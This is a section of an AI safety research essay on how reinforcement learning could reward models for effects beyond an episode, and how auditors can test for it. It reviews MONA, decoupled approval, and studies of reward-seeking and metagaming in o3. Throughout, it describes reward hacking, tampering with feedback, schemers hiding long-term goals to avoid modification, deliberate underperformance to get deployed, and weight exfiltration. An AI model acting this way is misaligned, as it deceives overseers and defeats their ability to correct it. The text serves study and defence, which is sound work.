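The main text and the appendix differ on how training handles the boundary between context windows. In the main text, value estimation continues across the boundary. In the appendix, the team sets the predicted value to zero there, gives every window the task's final reward, and shrinks each window's advantages according to how many trained tokens come later. Both may describe the same method, since the shared reward can carry the credit that a predicted value would have carried. Neither version passes credit to the next task, but an auditor would want to read that part of the code.

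In the early stage, the team also rewarded attempts for taking fewer steps than other equally accurate attempts at the same task. The reward is the average number of steps minus the attempt's own number, divided by the average. Suppose four equally accurate attempts take 20 steps each, so all get zero. If one took an extra step that slowed another to 40 steps, the average would rise to 25.25 and the first attempt's reward would rise to about 0.17. So the formula is safe only if attempts can't affect one another.

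The isolation is therefore important, and the evidence for it is thin. The team found that agents could recover reference answers from public repositories, so the agents had some outside access during training. The infrastructure can also save a half-finished task and start several attempts from that point, for example to practise recovering from trouble. If the policy being trained produced the saved states, its earlier behaviour would help determine where later attempts start. The team doesn't state whether either stage did this.

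Filtering tasks can give the policy's behaviour a similar influence. The team describes tasks that needed a broken tool, but the policy still succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts by reading the service's database directly. A filter based on success rates could select such a task, and training on it could reinforce the trick. In its latest audit of 4,352 attempts, the team confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on one task.

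The team also discards attempts that end in an infrastructure failure. This is harmless if failures happen at random, but if some actions cause more failures than others, the score no longer averages to zero over the remaining attempts.

The report supports the inference that no action got credit for another task's outcome. It doesn't give enough detail to tell whether starts, filters or discarded attempts changed the average direction of training. The team has released its training framework, Dressage, which could fill some of the gaps, though the release may not include the configuration of this run.

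### Replaying a batch

An auditor can run the credit test on recorded data. The auditor saves a batch together with the model, the critic and the sampling probabilities, recomputes the advantages, changes one later reward, and recomputes them again. The Accio Team's system already records much of what this requires, including the exact tokens, their probabilities and the model version used for each call.

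The auditor can change Tuesday's 10-point gift to zero and recompute Monday's advantage. If the code is correct and uses a critic, the advantage stays the same. If the end-of-episode flag is missing, the advantage falls by 10γλ, or 9.4 points at the common settings. If the baseline is the average of the other 127 episodes in the batch, the advantage rises by 10/127, or about 0.08 points. The sign and size of the change help identify the cause.

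The auditor should compare advantages instead of the final parameter change. If the program limits the size of the whole batch's gradient, altering one reward can rescale every episode's contribution, which would look like a leak. The auditor should also replay the unchanged batch several times to measure numerical noise. Heath (2026) notes in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that two standard training libraries can give different results even with fixed random seeds.

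A trained critic can cause this test to miss a fault. With λ = 0 and no flag, Monday's advantage contains the critic's prediction for Tuesday, not Tuesday's recorded reward, so changing that reward doesn't change the advantage. The auditor also has to remove the gifts from the critic's training data, refit the critic, and then recompute Monday's advantage.

Replay covers only what the program does after recording the rewards, so it can't reveal that two sandboxes share a folder. It also misses faults that pass the credit test, such as a sampler that repeats its random numbers.

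### Tracing dependence with backpropagation

An auditor can pack Monday's and Tuesday's episodes into one sequence, compute the loss on Tuesday's tokens alone, and use backpropagation to find the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding of each of Monday's tokens. If the attention mask works, all of these gradients are exactly zero. A non-zero gradient identifies a token through which the episodes are connected.

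This finds leaking masks and any layer that mixes examples. It doesn't find credit carried by rewards, because training code treats advantages as constants, so backpropagation stops at them. To check for that credit, the auditor can rewrite the advantage calculation so that gradients pass through it, then compute the derivative of each advantage with respect to each reward in the batch. With one-day episodes, correct end-of-episode flags and a fixed critic, the derivative of Monday's advantage is 1 with respect to Monday's reward and 0 with respect to every other reward. Without the flags, its derivatives with respect to the next three days' rewards are 0.94, 0.88 and 0.83 at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

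The gradient can be zero even when Monday's text affects the probabilities of Tuesday's tokens. Clipping makes the gradient zero in places where a larger change in the input would matter, and backpropagation doesn't capture the input's effect on discrete choices, such as which part of the network handles a token. An extra check that takes little compute is to replace Monday's text with something unrelated and confirm that the probabilities of Tuesday's tokens don't change.

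### Planting the two-choice game

The remaining test is to run the two-choice game through the production code and see what the agent learns. The auditor replaces the language model with a one-parameter policy, or with a small model that answers with one of two tokens, but keeps the real batch size, optimiser, data delay, reset code and task sampler. Krueger and colleagues describe their versions of this test as the first published method for checking whether an algorithm hides or reveals an incentive.

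The test needs controls. Without gifts, the same game is the drift test. Running the game with a deliberate fault, such as a deleted flag, shows whether the test can detect one.

Several runs are necessary because a fault may show in only some of them. If it shows in a fraction f of runs, the chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − f)ⁿ:

| Share of runs that show the fault | Chance that 12 runs miss it | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
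|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 28% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 299 |

Twelve clean runs are strong evidence against a fault as common as the one in Q-learning, which led to cooperation in ten of Krueger and colleagues' 30 runs. But at 95% confidence, they rule out only faults that appear in more than 22% of runs. Small samples also give poor estimates of how common a fault is. Three of the five Q-learning runs shown in the paper's main text ended in cooperation, compared with a third of the 30 runs.

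Counting how runs end can miss a small leak. If Monday's action gets credit for 1% of Tuesday's reward, the average update falls only from pq to 0.9pq, and the agent still learns to defect. But the same leak would teach the agent to take an action that adds more than 100 times as much reward to the next episode as it takes from its own. Measuring the average update can reveal the leak, but at q = ½ the gifts add so much noise that this takes about 40,000 episodes. A larger gift doesn't help, because the noise grows with it. Replaying one batch would show the leak almost immediately, so it makes sense to replay first and use the game for faults that replay can't find.

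A training program that passes the game could still reward a large model for its effects on later episodes. The game's one-parameter agent can't leave itself notes, exploit a shared cache or recognise a test. Its short episodes never time out or fill a context window, so the code that handles those events may never run. A batch in the real run may also contain only a few episodes of each kind, which changes what averages out before clipping.

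Context swapping worked in Krueger and colleagues' simple games but failed in their recommender. Only the more accurate recommenders shifted their audiences further under selection, so a weak learner can pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

### Drawing the training process

A causal influence diagram shows the variables in a training setup as nodes, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. It also marks the agent's decisions and the rewards that count for them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that, for a single decision, such a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a reward that counts for the decision.

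In the diagram of the two-choice game, arrows run from Monday's choice to Tuesday's start and on to Tuesday's reward. The diagram allows an incentive to control Tuesday's start if Tuesday's reward counts for Monday's choice, but not if only Monday's reward does.

The diagram can include connections that aren't in the training code. To draw it, an auditor has to ask what each episode writes to and what the next one reads, and may find that two sandboxes use the same package store, which the update rule doesn't show. The conclusions also don't require any numbers, so the auditor can reach them before knowing how large an effect is.

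The rule is general, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't compare the strength of different incentives, that it requires the causal links to be known, and that links are hard to show in a diagram when they change over time. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adds that earlier work on these incentives had covered only one agent making one decision, whereas a training run contains millions of decisions.

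The diagram also takes as given which rewards count for which decision, and a missing flag changes that. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, show that it can be hard to tell from an algorithm which rewards count for which decision. In their example, two versions of a Q-learning agent receive the same feedback and differ only in one correction factor, yet converge to different behaviour. The diagram would also not show the effect of a repeating random-number generator. No arrow leads from Tuesday's choice back to Monday's gift, so there is no incentive under the rule, but training still favours cooperation.

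### Isolated environments with random starts

The most direct way to simplify the proof is to prevent each episode from affecting later ones, by giving each a fresh environment and choosing its starting state independently of earlier behaviour. Then, as in the coin-toss version of the game, the model's behaviour has no benefit in later episodes that even a faulty update could reward.

The developer still has to show that the isolation works. The developer can have one episode write a distinctive marker to every place it can reach, then search for the markers in the next episode. The developer can also run a randomised experiment, in which the program rebuilds the environment from scratch before a random half of the episodes and uses the ordinary reset before the others. If nothing survives the ordinary reset, average reward should be the same in both groups.

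In the two-choice game at q = ½, rebuilding would remove the gift and lower the average from 5.5 to 0.5, a drop that would be visible within a few dozen episodes. Real leaks may be much smaller. For a task with a success rate near 50%, detecting a difference of one percentage point at two standard errors takes about 20,000 episodes in each half. The experiment also detects only leftovers that affect reward under the current policy, so it would miss a channel that no agent has yet learned to use.

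### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval for cases where a developer can't stop an agent from affecting its own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and sends the other, the query, to a supervisor, who scores how good that action would be. The update uses only the query and its score.

Suppose the action that the agent carries out adds some amount c to the supervisor's score, whatever the query is. The average contribution of c to the update is then

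average of c × average score of the query = 0

where the second "score" is the gradient of the query's log-probability. The two averages separate because the agent draws the query independently of the action that caused c. The gift cancels from REINFORCE in the same way. Interference that lasted into later episodes would cancel too, as long as it raised the ratings of all queries equally.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with it by pushing them. They counted an episode as tampered if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points:

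| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning on approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning with decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
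| Training on true rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-run reward with step-by-step approval. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off.

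The results are averages over two seeds per method. The supervisor was unusually well informed, because it was a network that the researchers had already trained on the same task with true rewards. The proof also fails if interference depends on the query, for example if the agent persuades a human supervisor to prefer one kind of action. The proof requires independent draws too. If the program reset its random-number generator before each draw, the query would always match the action taken, and the method would become ordinary training on approval.

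### MONA

MONA also relies on approval, but it keeps each step's own reward for the action the agent actually takes and adds an overseer's forecast to it. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinarily trained agent has an incentive to control all of these.

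In the two-choice game, suppose the overseer gives cooperating a points more approval than defecting. The average update is then

pq × (1 − a)

If the overseer foresees the gift and sets a to 10, the update is −9pq, the same as with full long-run credit. So watching the agent cooperate wouldn't show whether it learned to do so from the overseer's approval or because a flag was missing. Replaying the episodes with Tuesday's actual gift changed would show this, because under MONA Monday's credit would stay the same. The log should also show that the overseer scored Monday's choice before Tuesday began.

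Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to make the tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA scored lower than ordinary training on the training reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

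In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, which the monitor didn't detect. MONA reached roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its performance.

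In the third, an agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and then score twice. Heath calculated the final rates from data that the original researchers released. Ordinary training produced the trick in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA produced the trick in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that always used it at the start of training, so MONA can work even when the agent has already discovered the trick.

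The approval in that test came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced that policy with classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original test, and mostly ran one seed per setting. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

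Using MONA means giving up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players at the time. They prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how the expert would do from each new state. Full-horizon training will still typically earn more of the measured reward. In January 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the day and advised more monitoring instead.

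The implementation needs the same checks as any other. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into single steps before the update, so a 50-step episode has 50 boundaries where credit could leak. Heath's version uses a discount of 1, so discounting would not reduce the credit that leaks if a boundary flag is missing. It also includes an automatic test that each reward stays with its own step.

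Some kinds of reward hacking are possible even when the code is correct. In the programming task, a model could hard-code the expected answers in a single step, and MONA would reward it. An agent could also find the first stage of a longer trick by chance, because that stage earns reward by itself. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead loses 91. In the grid world, very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval.

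## Without such an incentive, can a model still plan beyond the episode?

An update rule that gives no credit for effects on later episodes doesn't penalise a model for having goals that extend beyond the episode. Suppose one model tries to get as many gold coins as it can within a ten-minute episode, and another tries to get as many as it can over all time. If nothing carries over between episodes, both do best by collecting every coin they can in the ten minutes. They take the same actions and earn the same reward, so even a correct update can't favour one over the other.

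The goals conflict only when the model can trade coins now for coins later. Suppose a model acts on the long-term goal with probability w and on the short-term goal otherwise. The goals recommend different actions in a fraction f of episodes, and in those episodes the long-term choice earns c less reward. Applying REINFORCE to the log-odds of acting on the short-term goal gives an average update of

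w(1 − w) × f × c

In the two-choice game, cooperating every day is best for the long-term goal, and defecting is best for the short-term goal. So f and c are both 1, w is p, and the update is pq, as before. If the choice came up in only one episode in a thousand, the push against the long-term goal would be a thousand times weaker. If a coin toss decided each start, defecting would be best for both goals, so f would be zero and the long-term goal could persist through any amount of training.

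Isolated environments are the simplest protection against a faulty update, but they also remove the situations in which a correct update would weaken a long-term goal. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (March 2026) similarly argues that if episodes can't affect one another, a model that wants reward across all of them may get through training without having to hide that goal.

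### A fault in the objective or in what the model learned

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two ways a model can end up caring about later episodes. One is a failure of outer alignment, where the training objective itself rewards performance across episodes, as in population-based training. The other is a failure of inner alignment, where training rewards only what happens within an episode but the model learns to care about later ones anyway. He finds the inner failure quite plausible, because far-sighted agents might be simpler or easier for training to find.

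One objection is that gradient descent should shorten a model's planning horizon to the end of the episode, since some of its parameters presumably control how far ahead it plans, and planning further earns no reward. Hubinger answers that an agent learns to discount per step within an episode and has no separate discount for the gap between episodes. If its actions can affect the next episode, it would naturally keep discounting at the same rate. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away would count for 37% of its value, whether or not an episode boundary came in between.

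In training, such an agent would lose reward whenever helping the next episode made it do worse in the current one. The habit of planning beyond the episode is more likely to last if the training episodes were isolated and the agent can first affect later episodes in deployment.

A missing end-of-episode flag is a fault in the objective, even if the developer's written objective is correct, because the program trains on a different one. Restoring the flag fixes that fault, but correcting the update rule doesn't fix an inner failure, so an auditor also needs evidence about the model itself.

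### Long-term goals that arise on their own

Carlsmith describes two ways a model could develop a goal that extends past the incentivized episode. The goal could arise for reasons unrelated to gaming the training process, or training could create it because having it leads the model to game that process.

He thinks the independent route is the more common story. A model learns to want coins over all time because this works as well in training as wanting coins now. Later it gains situational awareness, an understanding of how developers are training it. It then works out that earning high reward will protect its goal from modification, so it starts to pursue reward. The goal could also arise after situational awareness. A model trained to do science might come to want to understand as much of the universe as possible, and only later realize that performing well in training would help it do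 this.

Carlsmith's main argument for expecting such goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. "Solve the math problem I've been given" is a natural goal to learn, and a five-minute limit on the work doesn't necessarily limit the goal to outcomes within those five minutes. Limiting the goal that way may take extra work that developers don't know how to do.

Models may also measure time differently from the training process. The incentivized episode is a span of calendar time, but a model might learn that it has 100 clicks or a certain number of simulated steps. A task of 100 clicks could take minutes in training and weeks with a slow user. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about how models measure time makes long-term goals more likely, because a goal only stays within the episode if it is limited to some amount of calendar time.

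A third possibility is reflection. Training might produce a messy set of impulses to get coins, and the model might later decide that it really wants the most coins over all time. Some people have arrived at very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this comparison, since many people never reflect this way, and reflective people often still choose short-term goals.

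However, training doesn't directly push a model toward goals that extend beyond the episode, and it penalises those goals when they reduce reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it sometime in the next century. The letter might give the problem a better chance of being solved, but the model would get a low reward. Even a model that never does anything so obvious may waste effort on consequences that can't affect its reward.

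Developers can increase the penalty on purpose by offering the model a chance to give up coins in this episode for more coins later, and training it not to accept. In the formula above, this raises f. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method before a model has situational awareness, though he is unsure whether the tests would be varied enough to reliably remove goals that extend beyond the episode.

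After that, the model may refuse the trade because it recognises what the trade is for. Suppose an agent in the two-choice game wants coins over all time, and expects 100 days of training followed by 1,000 days of deployment. Cooperating throughout training would gain it about 900 coins. But if training then turned it into a defector, it would lose about 9,000 coins in deployment. It would do better to defect until training ended, provided defecting protected its goal and it could tell when training was over. Its behaviour in training would then match that of an agent with a short-term goal, and f would return to zero.

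That condition might not hold. Carlsmith points out that training keeps adjusting a model that is already gaming it, and may change the model's goals. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a situationally aware, goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and is trained with standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks.

### Long-term goals that training creates

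For the other route, Carlsmith imagines a model that wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode. Acting on that curiosity earns less than the maximum reward, so training will change the model. Training could make it want what the developers want, or could extend its curiosity far enough into the future that it has a reason to earn maximum reward now and satisfy its curiosity later.

Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve reward. Extending a model's horizon from ten minutes to eleven probably wouldn't make it game its training, especially if it still couldn't escape modification within that time. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It's hard to see which small adjustment would make him care mainly about the distant future.

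He doesn't think this settles the matter, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with billions of dimensions. People have made the same argument against the evolution of the eye. There is also an easier path if one long-term drive among many already leads to some gaming. Training could then strengthen that drive gradually, since each increase would earn a little more reward.

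If long-term goals arise by accident, only some of them will be ambitious enough to lead to scheming. If training instead searches, in effect, for any goal that leads a model to earn high reward, it might find one of these ambitious goals even if they are rare. But the search would also cover harmless goals, such as wanting the developers to get raises.

Some developers will want models with long-term goals. In *Two concepts of an episode*, another section of his report, Carlsmith describes a company that rewards a model now for actions that look likely to increase profit years later. If the supervisors judge well, the policy with the highest reward may really aim at long-term profit. The incentivized episode stays short, as it does under MONA, so developers could deliberately train a model to pursue long-term goals, and the training run could still pass the credit test.

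### Which motivations get selected

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) puts many of these arguments into one framework. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads the selection process to strengthen it. One predicts which patterns will gain influence by drawing a causal graph from actions, through reward, to influence on the model's behaviour in deployment.

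In its example, developers train a coding agent on the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Wanting to pass only the correct tests isn't the fittest motivation if passing mistaken tests also earns reward. Several very different motivations would lead to the maximum. One way to tell some of them apart is an honest test, in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour:

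| Motivation | What it aims for | Response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward on the present episode | Takes the reward |
| Influence-seeker | Influence on the model's behaviour in deployment | Gives up the reward to avoid exposure |
| Schemer | Something that influence would help bring about, such as more paperclips in the long run | Usually gives up the reward, unless it has a better route to its goal |
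| Kludge | Several narrow aims that together earn maximum reward | Depends on the aims |

Influence-seekers and schemers both give up reward now for influence later. Reinforcement learning alone would penalise them, but developers also decide which models to retrain or deploy. A reward-seeker reveals itself in the honest test, and developers then try to train that tendency away. The same test may favour schemers that are good enough at hiding. Schemers can also give up influence, for example by trying to copy their weights out of the company or making a deal with the developers, so selection doesn't always favour them most.

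Shortening the horizon has a limited effect in this framework. Training on a supervisor's approval, as in MONA, selects less strongly for motivations that aim at outcomes. But a schemer wants to be selected, so it will aim for approval as readily as for results. The post concludes that such supervision doesn't change how strongly training selects for schemers.

Several motivations can earn maximum reward, so the prediction also depends on which ones training finds easily. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. Wanting reward directly takes less reasoning, which favours reward-seekers, and habits suited to particular situations take even less. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental reasoning. A schemer that does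 nothing in training except earn reward might turn into a reward-seeker, because the unused parts of its motivation weaken. Present models often behave more like the pretrained model they started from than like any of these, partly because they never try many of the behaviours that would earn more reward.

The post describes several limits of its framework. Its basic graph assumes an idealised policy gradient in which reward explains all selection, but real algorithms may have quirks. A missing end-of-episode flag is one such quirk, and would add an arrow from the next episode's reward. The basic graph also leaves out ideas that spread through shared memory, as the notes left by OpenAI's agents did. If each update depends heavily on what the model has already learned, one graph for a typical episode may predict little. Future AI systems might also shape their successors' motivations so deliberately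 that the framework no longer applies.

### How much reward a reward-seeker wants

A model can want reward only for the present episode, or for every episode played by a model with the same weights. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* describes the second goal as much more dangerous and essentially a form of scheming. Copies of a model with this goal might cooperate with one another, and the model has a reason to stay deployed.

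Pretraining may lead a model to want reward across episodes, because people usually write about an AI system as a single entity with one name. Training in which episodes interact would discourage this. For example, a developer might have a model complete a task in one episode and confess any cheating in another. A model that wants reward across episodes may hide the cheating so that it can keep using the trick, which lowers its score for the confession.

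The penalty could change the model's goal or teach it to hide the goal. According to the post, a change of goal is somewhat more likely, because the two versions of the goal differ only in whose reward the model counts, so a small update might be enough. For near-future models that seek reward, the post estimates a 55% chance that the model wants only the present episode's reward, a 25% chance that it also wants reward from beyond the episode and hides this, and a 20% chance that it wants such reward without hiding it. These judgements are tentative and depend partly on an expectation that training episodes will interact.

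There is little evidence for the broader version. The post describes a model that researchers had deliberately made prone to reward hacking. When they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, the model reasoned about how to subtly weaken the instructions, although nobody would use the classifier in that episode.

### Measuring whether models side with the grader

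Experiments have begun to measure reward-seeking, but not its time horizon. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader valued completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies the same task. They did not put the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise that it was being tested.

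They applied this to saved checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained its capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% broke the promise | 9% | 78 points |

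Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The difference between the figures matters more than the figures themselves, because both sets of documents mention honesty often. At the early checkpoint, both sets made the model break its promise less often than before.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters such as quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, the models' preference between them changed little over the run. So the training seems to have increased sensitivity to graders in particular. In a separate test, other researchers had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, and this training raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

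Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. A late o3 checkpoint that breaks its promise might be aiming for the current score, or it might be trying to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal later. Either motive would produce the same 78-point difference.

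Their method could be adapted to measure horizon. The documents for one copy of the model could say that leaving notes in a workspace raises the scores of later episodes, and the documents for the other copy that it lowers them. Both sets would say that notes have no effect on the present score. A model whose goals concerned only the present episode should leave notes equally often in both cases, but a model that was hiding its goals might do the same. This applies the credit test to a model's beliefs instead of its training update.

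The rise in grader-following may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. This is useful because anyone can inspect the checkpoints and code, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result, which came from a different model and training run.

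More varied training could be one reason for the difference. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) uses a mathematical toy model in which more variety makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to take over, and enough variety makes it dominate even when it starts out very rare. A long or varied run could therefore lead to reward-seeking where a narrower one would not. Neither result shows whether credit crossed an episode boundary, since a model can learn to please its grader from correct per-episode updates.

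### Models that reason about being evaluated

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task, such as hidden tests or monitors. During o3's capabilities training, metagaming in its written reasoning increased on both alignment and capability tests. On the alignment tests, the share of reasoning that mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model hadn't trained on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

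One of their experiments comes close to testing whether a model plans beyond the episode. In one version, the researchers told the model that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose if it cared about being deployed. In another version, they told it that a score below the threshold would block deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over the training run only in the first version.

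Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming in that version rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the final model's behaviour was at least partly motivated by the consequences for deployment or its capabilities. Deployment comes after the episode, so this is some evidence that the model cared about later events. But the testers had described those events in the prompt, and the model may have guessed that the grader wanted it to respond to them. There is also some evidence against this concern for later events, since in a task about falsifying a survey, the model reasoned that "we only care about grade for this conversation."

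A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. In a task that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between capabilities training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

### Measuring what training selects

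While these experiments measure the models that training produced, Trait Selection Decomposition is an attempt to measure how training selects for traits. Van der Weij and colleagues introduced it on 3 December 2026 in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, together with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A trait is a feature of a model's behaviour that becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework breaks down the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures that drive it, and quantifies them. The researchers tested it on different training pipelines and models. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause.

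Helping later episodes could be one of the traits. An auditor would then have to separate the pressure created by an episode's own reward from the pressure created by later rewards. In the two-choice game, the auditor might do this by comparing each action's reward with its advantage. With correct code, cooperating earns 1 point less than defecting after the same start, and its advantage is also 1 point lower. If the end-of-episode flag is missing and the critic's input leaves out the start, cooperating still earns 1 point less that day, but at the common settings its advantage is 8.4 points higher on average, a mismatch that would reveal the leak.

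If a sampler tends to repeat its choices, the auditor needs to compare days that started the same way. When the correlation between successive choices is 0.5, cooperative days earn 4 points more on average than defecting days, but 1 point less when compared with defecting days that had the same kind of start. The auditor therefore has to record how each episode began as well as its reward.

Neither comparison would detect a long-term goal that never changes the model's behavior in training, because the measured selection for that goal would be zero whether or not the model had it.
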